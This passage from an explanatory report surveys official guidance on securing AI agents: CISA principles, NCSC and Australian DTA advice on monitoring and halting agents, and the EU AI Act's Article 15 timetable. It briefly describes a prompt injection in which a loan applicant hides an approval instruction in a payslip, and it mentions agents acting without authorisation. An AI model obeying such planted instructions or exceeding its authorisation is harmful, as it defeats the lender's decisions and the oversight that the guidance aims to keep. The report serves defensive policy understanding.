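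The agencies advise an operator that uses AI to limit its control of equipment without human involvement, and to set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual operation when the AI performs badly. The operator then has to maintain the older system as well as the new one. The agencies also warn that relying on AI can erode the skills needed to run the plant without it, so staff have to keep practising them.

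The principles are voluntary, according to a disclaimer at the end, and some operators may be far from following them. Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* reports a warning from the security company e2e-assure that attackers are already using AI while controls on operational technology lag behind official advice. e2e-assure sells security, so it has an interest in giving this warning, and the warning includes no measurements.

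### Advice on stopping an agent

Since May 2026, official advice has focused more on what an organisation should do once an agent is misbehaving. On 4 June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI in government. DTA (2026) describes it as guidance covering an agent's whole life, from design and memory to monitoring and safe shutdown. Authorised staff should be able to watch an agent in real time, adjust what it does and stop it. The addendum applies to government agencies and does not bind private businesses.

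Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which models did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to begin by asking how much autonomy a system needs, and not to rely only on safeguards built into the model. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends a sandbox that blocks network connections by default and allows only the necessary ones.

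The NCSC also advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and the model. For the refund shop, that would mean one switch that disables the refund tool and cancels the agent's credentials. Similar preparation would have helped Binance during the October theft. The interim advice applies until the NCSC finishes its formal guidance.

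In October three US agencies added a list of ten voluntary practices for what they call rogue agent incidents. The list covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Better reporting would ease the shortage of reliable incident counts, but a company can still choose not to disclose an embarrassing loss.

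The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Both the May guidance and the operational technology principles refer readers to them. A technical standard has no legal force of its own, but a contract can require a supplier to follow it. CISA and its partners say that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment.

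Voluntary advice can spread in a similar way. The analyst firm Forrester predicts in *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* that organisations outside government and critical infrastructure will adopt the May guidance too. Forrester was promoting its own framework for applying the guidance, so it has a reason to predict wide adoption.

### The European Union's binding duty

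The AI Act's *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Their security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

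These requirements were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Its main stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities they needed. The current timetable depends on the kind of system.

| System | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
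| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in civil aviation | Through aviation rules, in which the Commission must take the requirements into account |
| High-risk systems already in service when the rules start | Only after a significant change to their design |
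| High-risk systems already in service and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes |

The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses in Annex III, and refunding a torn jumper is not similar to any of them.

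By contrast, a lender that builds an agent to assess loan applications would need measures against prompt injection, where appropriate, from December 2027. An applicant might, for example, hide an instruction to approve the loan in an uploaded payslip. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but its list of attacks includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes this example well.

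Article 15 is much less clear about how good those measures have to be. It provides no figure for judging an agent that approves, say, 2% of the applications that contain such an instruction. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be eliminated, nobody could meet a duty to resist every attack, so the law needs some flexibility. The text leaves room for the lender to argue that 2% is appropriate because a member of staff checks every large loan, and for a regulator to reply that the lender should have used a bounded model call to read the payslip and kept the decision in ordinary code.

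The lender can also avoid the duty for some time. If it puts the agent into service in November 2027 and doesn't change the design significantly, the requirements won't apply to the agent. For systems sold to others, the European Union explains that once one unit is in service before the deadline, the maker can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

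This exemption could discourage improvements. A lender that later replaced its agent with a safer design might have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that left its agent unchanged would not. Companies also often replace the model inside an agent when a better one comes out, and the explanation of "significant change" in the regulation's preamble doesn't cover that case.

### Rules for particular industries

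None of these European provisions forbids a live language model in finance, medicine or aviation. In finance, the relevant listed use is credit assessment, which is subject to general requirements such as Article 15. The 2028 date applies to medical devices. In aviation, the new regulation requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components, so airlines won't know what those requirements mean in practice until the rules are written.

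The European Union also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", a term that determines whether the law treats some AI systems as high-risk. An AI system has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended only for convenience, efficiency or automation does not have a safety function, even if it is built into a regulated product. That part of the test depends on the maker's purpose rather than on what an attacker could do with the system. A model sold to save electricity at a pumping station could still do damage if it controlled the pumps and someone manipulated it.

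Older rules may restrict live models more than new AI laws do. CISA and its partners say that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that already apply to critical infrastructure, and that regulators may demand an audit trail that is hard to produce for a model's decisions. Where certification is compulsory, an operator can't lawfully install an uncertified agent in a safety system, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

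### Too cautious, or too general?

Many organisations have adopted AI without waiting for official advice. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the May guidance came out while businesses were racing to adopt AI. After the NCSC's August advice, Cunningham (2026) wrote in *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* that companies were already putting agents into production. She works for Darktrace, a security company that contributed to the operational technology principles. Advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is of limited use to a company that already depends on one for something important.

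People who defend computer networks raise a more direct objection. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes a speaker who expects that if attackers use agents, defenders will be "forced to respond at that same speed and use the same tools". Read literally, the May guidance would rule out an agent that can disconnect servers during an attack, because such an agent is neither low-risk nor confined to non-sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate has partly accepted the objection, since its separate advice on cyber defence lets AI take some limited actions alone. The objection is strongest for security work, where a delay can do serious harm, and weak for refunds, which can usually wait until the next morning.

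The opposite criticism is that the rules are too vague. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues compared Article 15 with machine learning research and identified legal challenges and shortcomings in its provisions. They hope their analysis will help those writing the standards and benchmarks meant to make the duty measurable. Without such standards, a regulator and a company can each read "appropriate" in their own favour.

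The May guidance has a related weakness. A company could adopt all of its more than 100 practices and still not know whether its agent was secure enough. The guidance partly acknowledges this, stating that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. It also arranges the practices by stage of work rather than by importance, so a small shop that can adopt only five gets little help in choosing them. Limits on the refund tool would protect the shop far more than a trust score for its agent, but the guidance lists both as recommended practices.

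Article 15's vagueness is a more serious problem than excessive caution in voluntary advice. Companies will have to comply with Article 15, and regulators will be able to fine them if they don't, but a company can ignore voluntary advice that it decides doesn't suit its circumstances.

### Does any authority recommend using AI only in development?

None of these authorities recommends restricting AI to use during development. The NCSC explicitly encourages adoption. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the agency expects agents to bring significant benefits, particularly for tasks that are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", and advises organisations to start small.

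Repetitive, well-understood tasks are also the easiest to turn into a fixed program. The DTA likewise sees particular promise for agents in "high-volume, rules-based workflows", but this is the work where a compiled workflow saves the most money and a live model is needed least. An organisation that limited its agents to the tasks these agencies favour could often have a model write the software instead. The agencies recommend considering simpler solutions, but they don't suggest that AI could write them.

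The agencies may be silent because their job is to help organisations secure the systems they choose to run. Using AI during development also has dangers, as Cline's users discovered, so an agency could reasonably hesitate to present it as the safe option.

The statement on safety decisions in operational technology comes closest to such a rule. It would keep a language model from deciding when to shut down a pump, but it does not prohibit using one to draft the shutdown program. Engineers at a waterworks could test that program, have it certified like any other, and run it without a model.
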